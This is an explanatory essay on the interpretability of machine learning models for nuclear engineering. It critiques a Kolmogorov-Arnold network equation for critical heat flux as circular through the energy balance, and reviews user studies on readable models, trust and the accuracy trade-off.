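Someone could check every term of the CHF equation and still not realise that its six inputs already determine the answer through the energy balance. The balance takes only a few steps to derive. The heated wall of a tube has an area of πDL, so a heat flux q delivers a power of q·πDL. Water flows through a cross-section of πD²/4, so G·πD²/4 kilograms pass each second, and each gains h_out − h_in of energy. In a steady test the two are equal:

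q·πDL = G·(πD²/4)·(h_out − h_in), so q = G·D·(h_out − h_in)/(4L)

Outlet quality, which enters through h_out, measures how far the water's energy is above that of liquid at its boiling point, as a fraction of the energy needed to turn that liquid into steam.

Le Corre and colleagues confirm that the outlet quality in the database was calculated from the measured heat and flow using this same energy balance, so the CHF went into calculating one of the inputs. The database's second row is an example. A tube 4 mm wide and 0.396 m long, with a flow of 142.7 kg/m²s, takes in water 317 kJ/kg below boiling and has an outlet quality of 0.79. Turning a kilogram of water into steam at that pressure takes 2,258 kJ, so the energy gain is 317 + 0.79 × 2,258, or 2,101 kJ/kg. The formula gives 142.7 × 0.004 × 2,101/(4 × 0.396) = 757 kW/m², which is the listed value. The other four rows that Le Corre and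 colleagues print agree to within about 2%. For the pyMAISE tube at 14.25 MPa, the balance, which has no fitted numbers, gives about 3,060 kW/m², practically the same as the KAN equation.

Le Corre and colleagues warn the benchmark's participants that anyone who uses outlet quality as an input must leave out at least one other quantity in the heat balance. W-3 follows this rule because it omits heated length, but the KAN equation uses every quantity in the balance.

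The problem becomes practical when a designer wants the CHF of a tube that nobody has tested. The designer has to guess a heat flux, work out the outlet quality it would produce, put that into the equation, and look for the guess that the equation returns unchanged. For the pyMAISE tube at 14.25 MPa, with values rounded and energy contents from steam tables, this gives:

| Guessed heat flux (kW/m²) | Outlet quality it would produce | CHF from the KAN equation | CHF from W-3 |
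|---|---|---|---|
| 1,530 | −0.12 | 530 | 5,000 |
| 2,700 | −0.01 | 2,600 | 3,380 |
| 3,060 | 0.02 | 3,060 | 2,910 |
| 3,500 | 0.07 | 3,500 | 2,370 |
| 4,000 | 0.11 | 3,860 | 1,780 |

The value from W-3 falls as the guess rises, so the two meet at only one point, about 3,000 kW/m², which is 3% below the listed value. The KAN equation returns roughly the guess that was entered, so a designer who tried either 3,060 or 3,500 would find the guess confirmed. A model that had learned the heat balance perfectly would return every guess unchanged and be useless for this purpose.

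The circularity is not always this bad. In another pyMAISE tube, at 6.7 MPa, raising the guess from 3,000 to 4,500 raises the KAN equation's output from about 3,200 to 4,300, so a designer could at least narrow the answer down. The first row of the table shows a different kind of failure. At 1,530 kW/m² the tube is running at half its limit, but the KAN equation puts the CHF at 530, which would mean the tube had already overheated. Each input is within its own range, so listing the lowest and highest value of each would not have warned anyone. The database contains no such combination of inputs, because every test in it ended at the CHF and not safely below it.

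An expert who suspects the heat balance can find traces of it in the formula. The three logarithms in B have similar multipliers, between 0.39 and 0.45, so their sum is roughly the logarithm of a product. In physical units, the sum is about 0.4·ln[G·(408 °C − T_in)/L] plus a constant, and the expression in brackets has the same form as G·(h_out − h_in)/L. The diameter term rises by 0.70 across the data, compared with 0.83 for 0.4·ln D. The fourth power then turns the logarithm back into something nearly proportional to the product. A plain KAN needs these steps to multiply because its nodes can only add. *KAN 2.0* (2024) introduces a version with multiplication nodes, which needs only one of them to learn a product.

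The claim that the equation captures "real, physical relations" is partly true, because conservation of energy is a real physical relation. But it applies to every tube of flowing water, including one that never comes near a boiling crisis, and it doesn't predict when a layer of vapour will cut the wall off from the liquid. The heat balance and the conditions for a crisis can even change in opposite directions as the tube widens. Widening the pyMAISE tube from 8 to 12 mm, with the other inputs fixed, raises CHF by 42% in the KAN equation and 50% in the heat balance, but lowers it by 21% in W-3. The heat balance value rises because the wall of a wider tube must supply more heat per square metre to reach the same outlet quality.

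Le Corre and colleagues also caution that a strong dependence in the data may have no physical basis. They give the example of heated length, which should hardly matter in a long tube, but which models of this database rely on heavily. They make the same point about inlet temperature, the input that the KAN equation used most.

The real problem is difficult. The standard lookup table, which engineers built from nearly the same data, uses only pressure, flow and local quality, with corrections for other shapes. Its typical error is nearly 39% when it predicts the CHF from those local conditions, compared with an average of 7% for the KAN equation. Part of that gap must reflect a better fit, since the table is coarse, but a good deal of it probably arises because the KAN equation's inputs contained the answer in another form.

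Leaving out one input removes the circularity, but it does not guarantee that a model has learned about boiling. *Data Collection with Non-Uniform Axial Power for Phase II* (2025) describes a neural network that had outlet quality as an input but not inlet temperature. It did well on evenly heated tubes that were not in its training data, but its accuracy dropped significantly on unevenly heated ones. Reactor fuel heats unevenly, usually more in the middle than at the ends. The lookup table, with a correction for uneven heating, also got worse, but its error rose only from about 20% to 36%.

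### Equations that run over the page

The third printed equation gives F-delta-H, the heat gained by the water in the hottest channel divided by the average over all the channels. Most people could follow that definition, but the KAN equation for it needs seven auxiliary expressions and some fifty fitted numbers. To find out what happens when the control rods move, a reader has to trace the rod position through three of those expressions, which then pass through an arctangent and two exponentials before they are combined. Panczyk and colleagues suggest that a KAN lets people see an input's effect by isolating the terms that contain it. That works for a sum, but in this equation the effect of the rods depends on nearly everything else.

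Even describing the formula correctly is difficult. According to the study's text, the fifth auxiliary expression feeds into the fourth, but in the printed formula it feeds into the third. The text also lists nine inputs, but one of them, a ratio of water gap widths, is missing from the formula, possibly because the program pruned it. These discrepancies are small, but a reader who tried to rebuild the equation from the text would get it wrong.

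Panczyk and colleagues defend the equation's length by comparing it with the alternative, a reactor physics code so complicated that people often treat it as a black box. The equation is faster, but it compares less well on understanding. The parts of a physics code represent physical processes, such as neutrons crossing a fuel assembly, and specialists can test each part against experiments or other codes. Nothing in the reactor corresponds to the equation's third auxiliary expression. A nuclear engineer can understand F-delta-H from its definition without being able to calculate it by hand, and learning to do so with the KAN equation need not improve that understanding.

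### Would a second fit give the same equation?

If fitting the same data twice gives two different formulas, it is hard to treat either as the explanation. Panczyk and colleagues compared the accuracy of their refits but not the formulas themselves.

Sovrano, Losavio and colleagues (2026) examined the formulas themselves in *In-Context Symbolic Regression for Robustness-Improved Kolmogorov-Arnold Networks*. They varied the random seed, network width, penalty strength and pruning schedule on physics problems from a standard test collection. The usual way of converting a KAN into an equation often produced different functions and final expressions after these minor changes. Like Bagrow and Bongard, they attribute this to converting each curve in isolation, where tiny differences can determine which function is chosen when several fit almost equally well.

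Their remedy is to judge each function by its effect on the whole network. The program replaces the most influential curve with one candidate, retrains the network briefly and records the error. It then restores the network and tries the next candidate. After testing them all, it keeps the one with the lowest error and moves on to the next curve. This is slow because every candidate for every curve needs its own round of training. A faster version mixes all the candidates on each curve during training and learns a weight for each, so only the highest-weighted ones need testing afterwards. In their experiments, the slower method cut the median test error by up to 99.8%, and both methods generally gave more consistent formulas.

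This is progress on a weakness of the original study, which converted each curve separately. But the test problems have known formulas, so a method can give consistent results by finding the right one. The CHF has no known formula, so a method could return the same equation every time either because it has found a real relationship or because it always converges on the same convenient approximation.

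Instability matters a great deal to anyone who wants to learn from a formula why boiling fails, but less to someone who only wants to calculate. W-3 is also one of many formulas that people could have fitted to the same experiments, and engineers can use it safely by fixing one version, testing it and recording its limits. They could treat a KAN equation the same way. For the pyMAISE tube, W-3 and the KAN equation give CHF values within 5% of each other at an outlet quality of 0.025, but in one equation a higher quality raises the CHF and in the other it lowers it. The close match in values therefore can't show which equation explains the CHF.

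### What a compact equation has to pass before it counts as a law

In *Machine Learning Meets High-Energy Nuclear Physics*, Chen, Ke and colleagues (2026) treat symbolic regression as a source of hypotheses. They do not consider a compact expression alone to be evidence for a new physical law. Its units must make sense, it must hold on data not used to find it, and it should agree with some independent piece of physics.

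Chen and colleagues' main example comes from particle collisions, where Makke and Chawla searched for a formula that predicts how many charged particles fly out with a given sideways momentum. The best one was c₀/(1 + c₁u³), where u is the square of that momentum. With its two constants refitted, the same form also described measured intervals that the search had not used. The fitted constants also agreed with a separate relation for the average sideways momentum, and Chen and colleagues give that agreement more weight than the quality of the fit.

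KANs can produce formulas that do well on a test like this. He, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Advancing Nuclear Physics with Machine Learning and Artificial Intelligence*, point to one for the binding energy of atomic nuclei that is consistent with the liquid drop model, a classic theory that treats a nucleus as a drop of fluid. The original study, *Kolmogorov-Arnold networks in nuclear binding energy prediction* (2024), reports that the formula has a typical error of 4.2 MeV on nuclei with even numbers of both protons and neutrons. He, Li and colleagues list errors of 0.25 to 0.30 MeV for the KAN approach at its most accurate, so the readable version is much less accurate. The formula is convincing because physicists already had a theory to compare it with.

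The CHF equation does poorly by these standards. Its constants depend on the dataset as much as on the water. Adding one 20-metre tube to pyMAISE's data would change the scaled length of every other tube, so the constants multiplying L would have to change too, even though the physics of boiling would not. The equation also climbs steeply towards 20.3 MPa, which matches nothing known about water. It does agree with one piece of independent physics, the heat balance, which engineers already knew.

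A specialist can establish all this because the equation is published, which is an advantage over a network's 71,014 weights. But the specialist also needs pyMAISE's ranges, the benchmark's account of how the outlet quality was calculated, steam tables and an older correlation for comparison. The formula contains none of these, and a technician needs only pyMAISE's ranges from that list to calculate 3,059 kW/m² correctly.

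## Do people make better decisions with a model they can read?

People who can calculate with a formula do not necessarily make good decisions with it. Experiments with several thousand participants have tested this, and they measure four things that are easy to confuse: whether readers can work out what a model will predict, whether they feel they trust it, whether they rely on it when it is right and overrule it when it is wrong (appropriate trust), and whether their final decisions are good. *Human-Centered Explainability in Interactive Information Systems* (Zhang, An and colleagues, 2025), a review of 100 user studies, describes evaluations that score trust, appropriate trust and task performance separately.

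Three doctors might add up a points score flawlessly and say they trust it equally, yet differ in how many decisions they get right. Suppose the score recommends the right treatment for 90 of 100 patients. The first doctor always follows it, so she gets 90 right and catches none of its mistakes. The second overrules it for 20 patients, including five of the ten it got wrong. She catches half of its mistakes but rejects 15 good recommendations, so she gets only 80 right. The third, whose trust is perfectly warranted, overrules it for just the ten and gets all 100 right.

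### Working a model by hand

Slack, Friedler and colleagues (2019), in *Assessing the Local Interpretability of Machine Learning Models*, recruited 1,000 people online and asked each of them to run three models by hand. One was a decision tree, one was a logistic regression (a weighted sum converted into a probability), and one was a tiny neural network with three nodes in its middle layer. The data were artificial, so background knowledge was no help. Worksheets led people through the arithmetic for the regression and the network. After giving a yes-or-no answer, participants saw one input change and had to give the new answer without a fresh worksheet. These are the results for the 930 people who passed a simple addition check and said they had really tried:

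| Model | Ran it correctly | Correct after one input changed | Both correct |
|---|---|---|---|
| Decision tree | 77% | 77% | 64% |
| Logistic regression | 64% | 62% | 46% |
| Neural network | 60% | 54% | 36% |

Guessing would get half the answers right in each of the first two columns, so these figures overstate what participants could do. If everyone who could not run a model guessed, only about 27% of participants could run the logistic regression, even with a worksheet, and about 54% could run the tree.

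With a worksheet, participants could run the neural network about as easily as the regression, and the small difference was not statistically significant. When an input changed, they did worse with the network, no better than chance. Being able to repeat a calculation is therefore a weak test of whether a model is readable. The advantage of a readable model is that people can see what a change in the inputs would do.

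Slack and colleagues also counted the operations each task required. They counted three operations for every branch of a tree and two for the end point, so a path with five branches takes 17. People took longer as the count rose, and some spent over half an hour on a neural network. Trees were the only models for which accuracy clearly fell as the count rose. Participants struggled with models of more than about 100 operations, but only neural networks were that large, so the cause could be either the size or the type of model. The KAN equation for critical heat flux has 64 operations, not counting the look-ups that Slack and colleagues include. Some of the 64 are functions like artanh, which a high-school graduate may never have seen.

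The kind of complexity matters as well as the amount. In *An Evaluation of the Human-Interpretability of Explanation*, Lage, Chen and colleagues (2019) ran six experiments with rule sets that supposedly predicted which meals or medicines would suit various aliens, a subject nobody knows about in advance. They recruited 900 people and analysed the answers of the 367 who passed the practice questions and did not appear to get distracted. Each newly defined concept added about six seconds to the time people took to answer correctly, and each extra line added about one second. Repeating the same conditions in several rules made no significant difference. People took about 8 to 13 seconds longer when a concept had its own name and line than when its conditions were written out wherever they applied, although programmers and mathematicians usually define terms to make things easier.

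None of these changes significantly affected accuracy. Lage and colleagues think this is because they told participants to put accuracy before speed, so any difficulty showed up as extra time. Leaving out people who failed the practice questions may also have hidden some errors. As with the neural network in the other experiment, people found it harder to say what would happen if an input changed than to work out a single answer.

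If the result for rule sets also holds for equations, the KAN equation for F-delta-H is likely to be hard to follow, because each of its seven auxiliary expressions is a new concept that the reader has to keep track of.

People can sometimes predict a model's output about as well without seeing how it works. In *It's Just Not That Simple*, Bell, Solano-Kamaiko and colleagues (2022) recruited 336 people who worked in education or real estate. The education workers used models that predict whether a pupil will fail, and the real estate workers used ones that predict whether a house will sell for at least $645,000. Each participant saw one readable model, either a decision tree or a weighted sum, and one black box made of many trees, with or without SHAP values. Bell and colleagues found no significant difference between the readable and black-box models in how well people anticipated the output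 or named the most important input. People also found the readable models more confusing. Those who saw a decision tree often assumed that the top input was the most important, which was not always true.

This is weaker evidence against readable models than it seems. Every participant received a ranking of the inputs by overall importance, so the experiment compared a summary alone with a summary plus a formula or tree. The question about the most important input was also misleading, because it was shown with a particular pupil or house but was about the model as a whole. Still, the result suggests that a good summary may be as useful as the full model for a simple yes-or-no prediction.

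### A formula for how readable a formula is

Symbolic regression researchers usually measure readability by the length of the equation. Aldeia and de França (2024), in *Interpretability in Symbolic Regression*, call this a vague notion of interpretability. The survey in *Learning a Formula of Interpretability to Learn Interpretable Formulas* provides an alternative based on how people read equations.

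Virgolin and colleagues, who ran the survey, generated 1,000 random formulas and collected 2,672 answers from 334 people, whom they reached through universities, Twitter and a mathematics forum on Reddit. One question asks for the approximate value of (5x₁ + 1)/cos(x₂ − 3.14) when x₁ is 8 and x₂ is 6.28, with four options to choose from (the answer is −41). Others ask, for example, whether a formula always has a value as one variable moves through a range. They multiplied the share of correct answers by the respondents' average confidence, on a scale from 0 to 1, and fitted a formula to the result:

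readability (%) = 79.1 − 0.2s − 0.5p − 3.4f − 4.5c

Here s is the number of symbols (variables, constants and operations), p is the number of operations, f is the number of operations other than addition, subtraction, multiplication and division, and c is the number of times one of those f operations directly contains another. The equation x·x − cos(x) has six symbols and three operations, one of which is a cosine, so its readability is 79.1 − 1.2 − 1.5 − 3.4 = 73%. A formula would score 73% if, for example, 80% of answers were correct and the average confidence was about 0.91.

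| Equation | Symbols | Estimated readability |
|---|---|---|
| x·x − cos(x) | 6 | 73% |
| sin(x) + √x·cos(x) | 8 | 65% |
| sin(cos(√x)) | 4 | 58% |
| KAN equation for critical heat flux | 117 | −24% |

A search that favours short equations would rank sin(cos(√x)) above the other three, but the survey formula ranks it below two longer ones because its functions are nested. *Interpretable Symbolic Regression for Data Science* (de Franca, Virgolin and colleagues, 2023) makes the same point with a similar pair of expressions. The longer one is easier to reason about because a reader can consider its parts one at a time.

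The negative percentage for the CHF equation is impossible. The equation is much larger than the random formulas in the survey, so it is far outside the range where the readability formula is valid. Even within that range, the formula accounts for only about half of the variation in readability. Like a node count, it also ignores how familiar the symbols are to the reader.

Multiplying correctness by confidence can also give the same readability score to formulas that are not equally safe. A formula scores 40% if half its readers get it right with a confidence of 0.8, or if 80% get it right with a confidence of 0.5. The first case is much worse for safety, because many of the readers are wrong and fairly sure of themselves.

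Virgolin and colleagues also ran a symbolic regression search that used their formula instead of length to measure simplicity. At similar points on the trade-off between accuracy and simplicity, the equations it found were usually at least as accurate as those from a search that minimised length. The researchers also judged these equations more readable, but did not test this on new readers. A follow-up, *Model Learning with Personalized Interpretability Estimation (ML-PIE)* (2021), presents a method that instead learns what an individual user finds readable.

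### Feeling trust

In a 2022 symbolic regression competition, programs produced equations to predict the next day's COVID-19 cases, hospitalisations and deaths in New York state. An infectious disease specialist rated the statement "I trust this model" from 1 to 5 for each equation, and the final score combined this rating with accuracy and simplicity. The winning program, uDSR, produced what de Franca and colleagues describe as a plausible linear model with one interaction, a term in which two inputs act together.

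This is weak evidence that reading an equation produces trust. There was only one expert, who also saw the program's name, its accuracy and simplicity scores, and plots of its predictions beside the actual values. A good plot might have earned the same rating without an equation. de Franca and colleagues acknowledge that comparing the models was difficult even for an expert, who first had to decide what an interpretable model was. The competition also didn't test whether the expert would notice if a trusted equation was wrong.

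In *Interpreting Interpretability*, Kaur, Nori and colleagues (2020) tested whether specialists notice faults. They planted six common problems in 1994 census data and the accompanying tasks, then gave both to 11 data scientists at a large technology company. Six participants had an additive model, with a plot of the curve for each input. The other five had SHAP plots of a black-box model. For one problem, they changed the ages of 10% of the high earners to 38, so the plots showed a strange jump in income at that age.

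On average, the data scientists found 2.5 of the six problems. Ten doubted that a model trained on 1994 data would work today, but only four noticed the problem with age, and only one noticed that the same type of employer appeared under three names. Yet their average confidence that they understood the plots was 5.6 out of 7. One participant said of the jump at 38, "Not sure why, but the explanation clearly shows it... makes sense."

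Kaur and colleagues then surveyed 197 people with experience of machine learning. About half saw plots with the input names rearranged so that the least important inputs appeared most important. This group had less confidence in the model but was about as likely as the others to call it ready for use. About two-thirds of all participants rated it ready. Kaur and other colleagues (2024) report that several further studies, of both practitioners and ordinary users, also found that people misuse these tools and trust them too much.

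In the survey, people with the additive model read the plots more accurately and with less effort than people with SHAP, and they were more suspicious of the model when the names were rearranged. The two groups saw different underlying models, but these were about equally accurate. This is fairly good evidence that specialists do better with a readable model than with a post-hoc explanation, although many of them trusted both too easily.

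### When a clear model is wrong

*Manipulating and Measuring Model Interpretability* (Poursabzi-Sangdeh, Wortman Vaughan and colleagues, 2018) reports the most direct test of warranted trust. In four experiments, 3,800 people recruited online estimated the prices of New York apartments with help from a model that computed a weighted sum. In the first experiment, the model used either two inputs or eight, and people saw either the weights or only the inputs and the predicted price. The versions gave the same predictions for almost every apartment, so differences in people's behaviour came from how the researchers presented the model.

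People who saw the weights of the two-input model were the best at predicting its output, but they followed it no more closely than people given the eight-input model as a black box followed theirs. On ordinary apartments, people with any version of the model did better than people without one, but they would have done better still by copying its answers.

The model added $350,000 for every bathroom, however few bedrooms there were, so it valued a one-bedroom apartment with three bathrooms at $700,000 more than the same apartment with one bathroom. People who could see the model's weights, including the bathroom weight that explained the error, corrected this inflated price less than people who could not.

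The result held when the researchers divided the prices by ten to make them typical of the United States. It disappeared in the third experiment, where people wrote down their own estimates for all the apartments before they saw the model. This experiment also measured how far the model changed people's minds:

weight of advice = |final estimate − first estimate| / |model's prediction − first estimate|

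Someone who starts at $1.0 million, sees a prediction of $1.4 million and settles on $1.2 million gives the prediction a weight of 0.5. The average weight was about the same for the clear two-input model and the eight-input black box. The average weight did not change significantly when the researchers attributed the black box's predictions to a human expert.

Poursabzi-Sangdeh and colleagues suspected that the weights were distracting people from the apartment itself. In the last experiment, they showed some participants a message saying that the combination of bedrooms and bathrooms was unusual. Without the message, participants who saw the weights corrected the price less than those who didn't, as before, but the message nearly eliminated the difference. This is consistent with distraction, although the experiment didn't measure where people were looking.

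People's reported trust in a model was a poor guide to how much they relied on it. In the first experiment, participants reported slightly more confidence in the clear two-input model than in the eight-input black box, by a quarter of a point on a five-point scale, but they did not rely on it more. In the second experiment, even reported confidence did not differ significantly.

A later analysis of the first two experiments found that people who used the clear eight-input model were the worst of any group at predicting the model's output, strayed furthest from its advice and made the largest errors on ordinary apartments. The researchers had not planned this comparison, so it needs more caution than the main results. But many people could not use this eight-term sum well, and it is far simpler than any of the KAN equations that Panczyk and colleagues print.

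### Would professionals do better?

The apartment experiments tested a single kind of model on members of the public, who were paid a flat fee regardless of how well they did. Engineers and doctors know their subjects better and face more serious consequences for mistakes, so a reactor operator may not make the same errors at the same rate.

However, expertise may protect people less than it seems. Most adults know that a one-bedroom apartment rarely has three bathrooms, so the participants probably had the knowledge they needed but did not use it until they were reminded. Most of the data scientists missed the planted problems despite their relevant training, although the more experienced people in the survey were somewhat less inclined to accept nonsensical explanations. The education and real estate workers did not do significantly better with readable models either. But none of these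 people were licensed professionals making decisions they would have to answer for, so experiments on clinicians are a better guide to medicine.

The findings probably apply more to operators than to regulators. An operator uses a model on the case at hand, often quickly, as the participants did, while a regulator can spend months looking for inputs that would make it fail. Poursabzi-Sangdeh and colleagues looked for such inputs when they designed the experiment. They saw from the weights that the model overvalued bathrooms, and chose apartments to exploit this. They note that this would have been harder with a black box. Seeing the equation can therefore help a reviewer find a fault before the model is used, even if it can also distract a user from that fault later.

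They suggest hiding a model's workings until the user asks for them, getting users to make their own estimates first, and warning them about unusual cases. Their experiments directly support only the warning, which would be harder to design for a reactor than for an apartment. A reactor warning would have to detect unusual combinations of inputs even when each input is within range, as in the case where the KAN equation badly underestimated the CHF.

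## Does a readable model cost accuracy, and when is the cost worth paying?

A reviewer who can read a model may find its faults, but that doesn't justify using the model if it makes many more errors than a black box would. The computer scientist Cynthia Rudin argues in *Stop Explaining Black Box Machine Learning Models for High Stakes Decisions* (2018) that people rarely have to choose between readability and accuracy. She thinks organisations making serious decisions should use interpretable models from the start, instead of explaining a black box afterwards, because the explanations are unreliable and the black box is often no more accurate.

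### The case against explained black boxes

Post-hoc explanations don't match their black-box models everywhere. If one did, people could discard the model and predict with the explanation instead. An explanation that agrees with the model in 90% of cases is wrong about it in the other 10%, and users can't tell which cases those are.

An explanation can also reproduce a model's outputs while describing the wrong calculation. The news organisation ProPublica fitted a simple model, with race as an input, to the scores from COMPAS, the secret formula for predicting reoffending. It then accused COMPAS of depending on race. Rudin replies that COMPAS may not use race at all, because its scores could correlate with race through age and criminal history. This criticism is stronger against explanations that imitate a model than against SHAP.

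COMPAS is also Rudin's main example of needless complexity. In data from Broward County, Florida, a list of three rules that uses only age, sex and the number of past offences predicts rearrest about as well as COMPAS, which needs more than 130 factors. If staff mistype 1% of entries at random, about 73% of people will have at least one mistake in their COMPAS record, compared with 3% for the rule list.

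Reading a model can even improve accuracy. When Rudin worked on predicting electrical failures under New York's streets, switching algorithms changed performance by at most 1%. The team gained much more by reading the results to find and correct errors in the data. This is a good reason to build a readable model early in a project, but a team could then train a neural network on the corrected data.

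Rudin suggests governments could ban black boxes from certain high-stakes decisions when an equally accurate interpretable model exists. A weaker rule would require anyone who introduces a black box to report how well interpretable models do on the same task.

### Why a simple model is often good enough

*Amazing Things Come From Having Many Good Models* (Rudin, Zhong and colleagues, 2024) compared several models on data from the credit-scoring company FICO. The models used 23 facts about a person's credit history to predict whether that person would default on a loan.

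| Model | Correct predictions |
|---|---|
| Random forest (many trees that vote) | 69.7% |
| Neural network with eight layers | 72.2% |
| Boosted trees (many small trees added together) | 72.3% |
| Logistic regression | 73.1% |
| Two-layer additive model | 73.8% |

Each figure varied by about two points between test samples, so most of these differences mean little. A single decision tree with seven end points also got about 72% right. FICO had released the data for a competition to explain black-box models, because the organisers did not expect an interpretable model to do this well. The comparison leaves out newer neural networks trained in advance on many other tables, so it doesn't show whether those are more accurate.

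Rudin and colleagues explain results like this by the Rashomon effect, statisticians' name for cases where many very different models fit the data about equally well. A simple model is likely to be among them.

*On the Existence of Simpler Machine Learning Models* (2019) turns the idea into a theorem. For example, suppose every complicated model has a simple neighbour that gives a different answer for at most 3 patients in 100. A complicated model that is right for 74% of patients then has a simple neighbour that is right for at least 71%. If 71% is close enough to the best accuracy to count as good, the neighbour is good too. Two complicated models that disagree about more than 6 patients in 100 can't share a neighbour. So if five complicated models are each right for 74% of patients and all differ from one another by that much, there are at least five good simple models.

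According to *Leo Breiman, the Rashomon Effect, and the Occam Dilemma* (Rudin, 2025), the argument requires that outcomes be noisy enough and that simple functions can approximate complicated ones. According to *A Path to Simpler Models Starts With Noise* (2023), noise matters because analysts who understand the risk of fitting it naturally move to simpler models, and a larger share of those models are about equally good. For the second condition, small decision trees can often approximate deeper ones. But the theorem guarantees only a model simpler than the original, which may still be too large to read.

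In an earlier survey, Rudin and colleagues suggest a quick check. If several very different algorithms perform about equally well on a dataset, a simple accurate model may exist for it. The US database of critical heat flux (CHF) does not clearly pass. Helmryd Grosfilley, Robertson and colleagues (2025) tried three algorithms on it in *Investigation of Machine Learning Regression Techniques to Predict Critical Heat Flux*. The ratio of predicted to measured CHF had a standard deviation of 12.3% for a neural network and 17.7% for the other two. The theory therefore gives no reason to expect a simple accurate equation for CHF, but one might exist anyway, since many laws of physics are short and involve almost no randomness.

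When many models predict well, people can also learn less from reading any one of them. In the credit data, shuffling the values for how much of their credit limit people had used raised the logistic regression's error by 23% but did not change the additive model's. The two models predict about equally well, so neither can show by itself what causes people to default.

### Images, text and many outputs

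Rudin accepts that neural networks dominate work on images and language. A photograph either contains a chair or it doesn't, so there is little noise to limit a complicated model's accuracy. A score that gave points to individual pixels would also be useless, because a single pixel means nothing by itself.

Rudin's alternative for images is a neural network that compares parts of a picture with parts of its training pictures. It might classify a bird as a clay-coloured sparrow because the head and throat resemble those of known sparrows. These networks were about as accurate as the ordinary networks they were based on. People can look at the comparisons and judge whether they make sense, but they can't work out the similarity scores by hand, so the network is not a symbolic model.

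Text is sometimes easier to handle. The New York project's data included repair tickets that dispatchers had typed, and the team's most accurate models used a few meaningful inputs that people had built from messy records. This approach won't work for a task such as translation, where the output is also text.

Having many outputs creates a different problem, as with the KAN for a research reactor's 22 fuel elements. A neural network can use the same intermediate results for every output, but separate equations have to repeat those calculations. A reviewer then has to check each equation.

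### Trusting what nobody can explain

The philosopher Alex John London makes the opposing case in *Artificial Intelligence and Black-Box Medical Decisions* (2019). Doctors prescribed aspirin for decades before anyone knew how it worked, and nobody fully understands why lithium helps people with bipolar disorder. Doctors were still right to use both, because there was good evidence that the drugs helped. Many convincing medical explanations have also turned out to be false. London concludes that careful testing should count for more than an account of how a model works, and that insisting on explanations could leave patients with less accurate diagnoses.

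The philosopher Maya Krishnan argues in *Against Interpretability* (2020) that people usually want interpretability as a means to another goal, such as detecting discrimination, and can often reach that goal in other ways. For example, a hospital can compare a model's error rates for men and women without seeing its formula.

Rudin's examples suggest a reply to London's comparison of black boxes with drugs. One neural network for reading chest X-rays had learned to use the word "portable" on the image, which describes the equipment and not the patient. This shortcut would improve the model's score in a test at the same hospital, and the model would fail only when the equipment changed. The pneumonia model that rated asthma patients as low risk was likewise accurate on past records. A drug trial measures what happens when doctors give the drug, whereas most tests of a predictive model only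 compare its predictions with past outcomes. London's comparison therefore supports black boxes that have passed a trial in use, which is a much higher standard than a good score on old data. Rudin concedes that even a post-hoc explanation would have exposed the X-ray shortcut.

People also have to combine a prediction with other information they have. COMPAS ignores the seriousness of the current crime, and a judge who doesn't know this can't adjust for it properly. But a published list of inputs would solve that problem without a readable formula, which supports Krishnan's argument.

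If a readable model is as accurate as a black box, London has little reason to prefer the black box, so the two sides disagree less than it seems. They disagree when the black box is more accurate, and the choice then depends on how much more accurate it is and whether the tests resemble the conditions of use.

### How much accuracy is at stake for critical heat flux?

Engineers already rely on the 2006 Groeneveld lookup table, which lists the critical heat flux (CHF) in a tube of standard width for set values of pressure, flow rate and outlet quality. They interpolate between the nearest entries and correct for the tube's diameter. Anyone can repeat these steps, so the table is interpretable, but engineers can't tell from it why one entry is higher than the next.

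The table comes from the US tube database now used for machine learning. *Critical Heat Flux (CHF) Benchmark Exercise* (Le Corre, Delipei and colleagues, 2025) presents preliminary results from the Nuclear Energy Agency (NEA) benchmark on this database. Thirty-one institutions submitted 48 models, mostly neural networks and collections of decision trees. One was a KAN, and none was listed as symbolic regression. On the public data, the best models had errors three to five times lower than the table's. On measurements the participants had not seen, the best models were two to three times better than the table within the range of the training data, and up to twice as good for tubes wider than 16 mm.

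These comparisons were uneven because most of the models used the heated length and the table does not. Le Corre and colleagues also had participants vary one input while holding the others fixed. The models disagreed widely wherever there were no measurements, even at values inside the overall range, so a good test score is weak evidence of accuracy in those gaps. The full report is due at the end of 2026, according to the schedule in OECD NEA's *Task Force on Artificial Intelligence and Machine Learning for Scientific Computing*. A second phase, which covers interpretability and more complex shapes, has its first submission deadline in September 2027.

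Two tests in CTF, a computer code that simulates water flow through reactor cores, allow a fairer comparison. They come from *Deployment of Traditional and Hybrid Machine Learning for Critical Heat Flux Prediction* and *Assessment of Machine Learning-Based Critical Heat Flux Models* (Furlong, de Melo Monteiro and colleagues, 2026). The table gives average errors on tubes excluded from the training data.

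| Inputs | Equation or lookup table | Neural network | Network that corrects the equation or table |
|---|---|---|---|
| Diameter, pressure, flow rate, outlet quality | Lookup table: 20.0% | 13.8% | 12.7% |
| The same, plus heated length | None tested | 8.8% | 8.3% |
| Diameter, heated length, pressure, flow rate, energy needed to bring the incoming water to boiling | Bowring correlation: 9.0% | 3.3% | 2.9% |

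The rows are only roughly comparable, because the test samples differ and the averages in the last row leave out each model's 12 largest errors. With the same four inputs, the neural network's error was about a third lower than the lookup table's, a much smaller gain than the one in the benchmark's headline figures. Adding heated length as an input reduced the network's error by a larger percentage than switching from the table to the network did.

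How engineers use an equation matters even more, because someone who knows the formula can still get very inaccurate answers from it. The 1972 Bowring correlation had an average error of 9% when the researchers started from the inlet conditions and solved it together with the energy balance. In the 2026 test, the code put the outlet quality directly into the same correlation, and the average error was 100%.

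A designer knows all five inputs in the last row in advance, so the gap between 9.0% and 3.3% is probably the best available estimate of the accuracy lost by using a readable model here. That estimate may be too high, because the Bowring correlation comes from about 3,800 measurements and some of the test tubes were outside its range of validity, while the neural network was trained on most of the database. A new equation fitted to the same data with the same inputs might do better. The KAN equation's 7% doesn't show whether it would, because that equation's inputs are circular.

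### Letting a network correct a known equation

The last column shows a compromise called a hybrid model. The researchers use a known correlation to calculate the CHF for every training experiment, subtract the result from the measured value, and train a neural network to predict the difference. For a new tube, they add the network's predicted difference to the correlation's result. If the correlation gives 2,000 kW/m² and the network predicts that this is 150 kW/m² too low, the hybrid's answer is 2,150 kW/m².

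An engineer can check the 2,000 by hand and see that the correction is 7.5%, but can't see the reason for the correction. A very large correction is a useful warning that the correlation doesn't suit the case.

Hybrids help most when data are scarce. *Deployment of Traditional and Hybrid Machine Learning for Critical Heat Flux Prediction* recounts an earlier study in which a neural network trained on nine measurements had an error of 48%. Hybrids trained on the same nine had errors below 6.4%, only slightly better than the correlations alone, so nearly all of their accuracy came from the correlations. With about 20,000 measurements, the hybrid's error was only slightly lower than a plain network's, at 2.9% against 3.3%.

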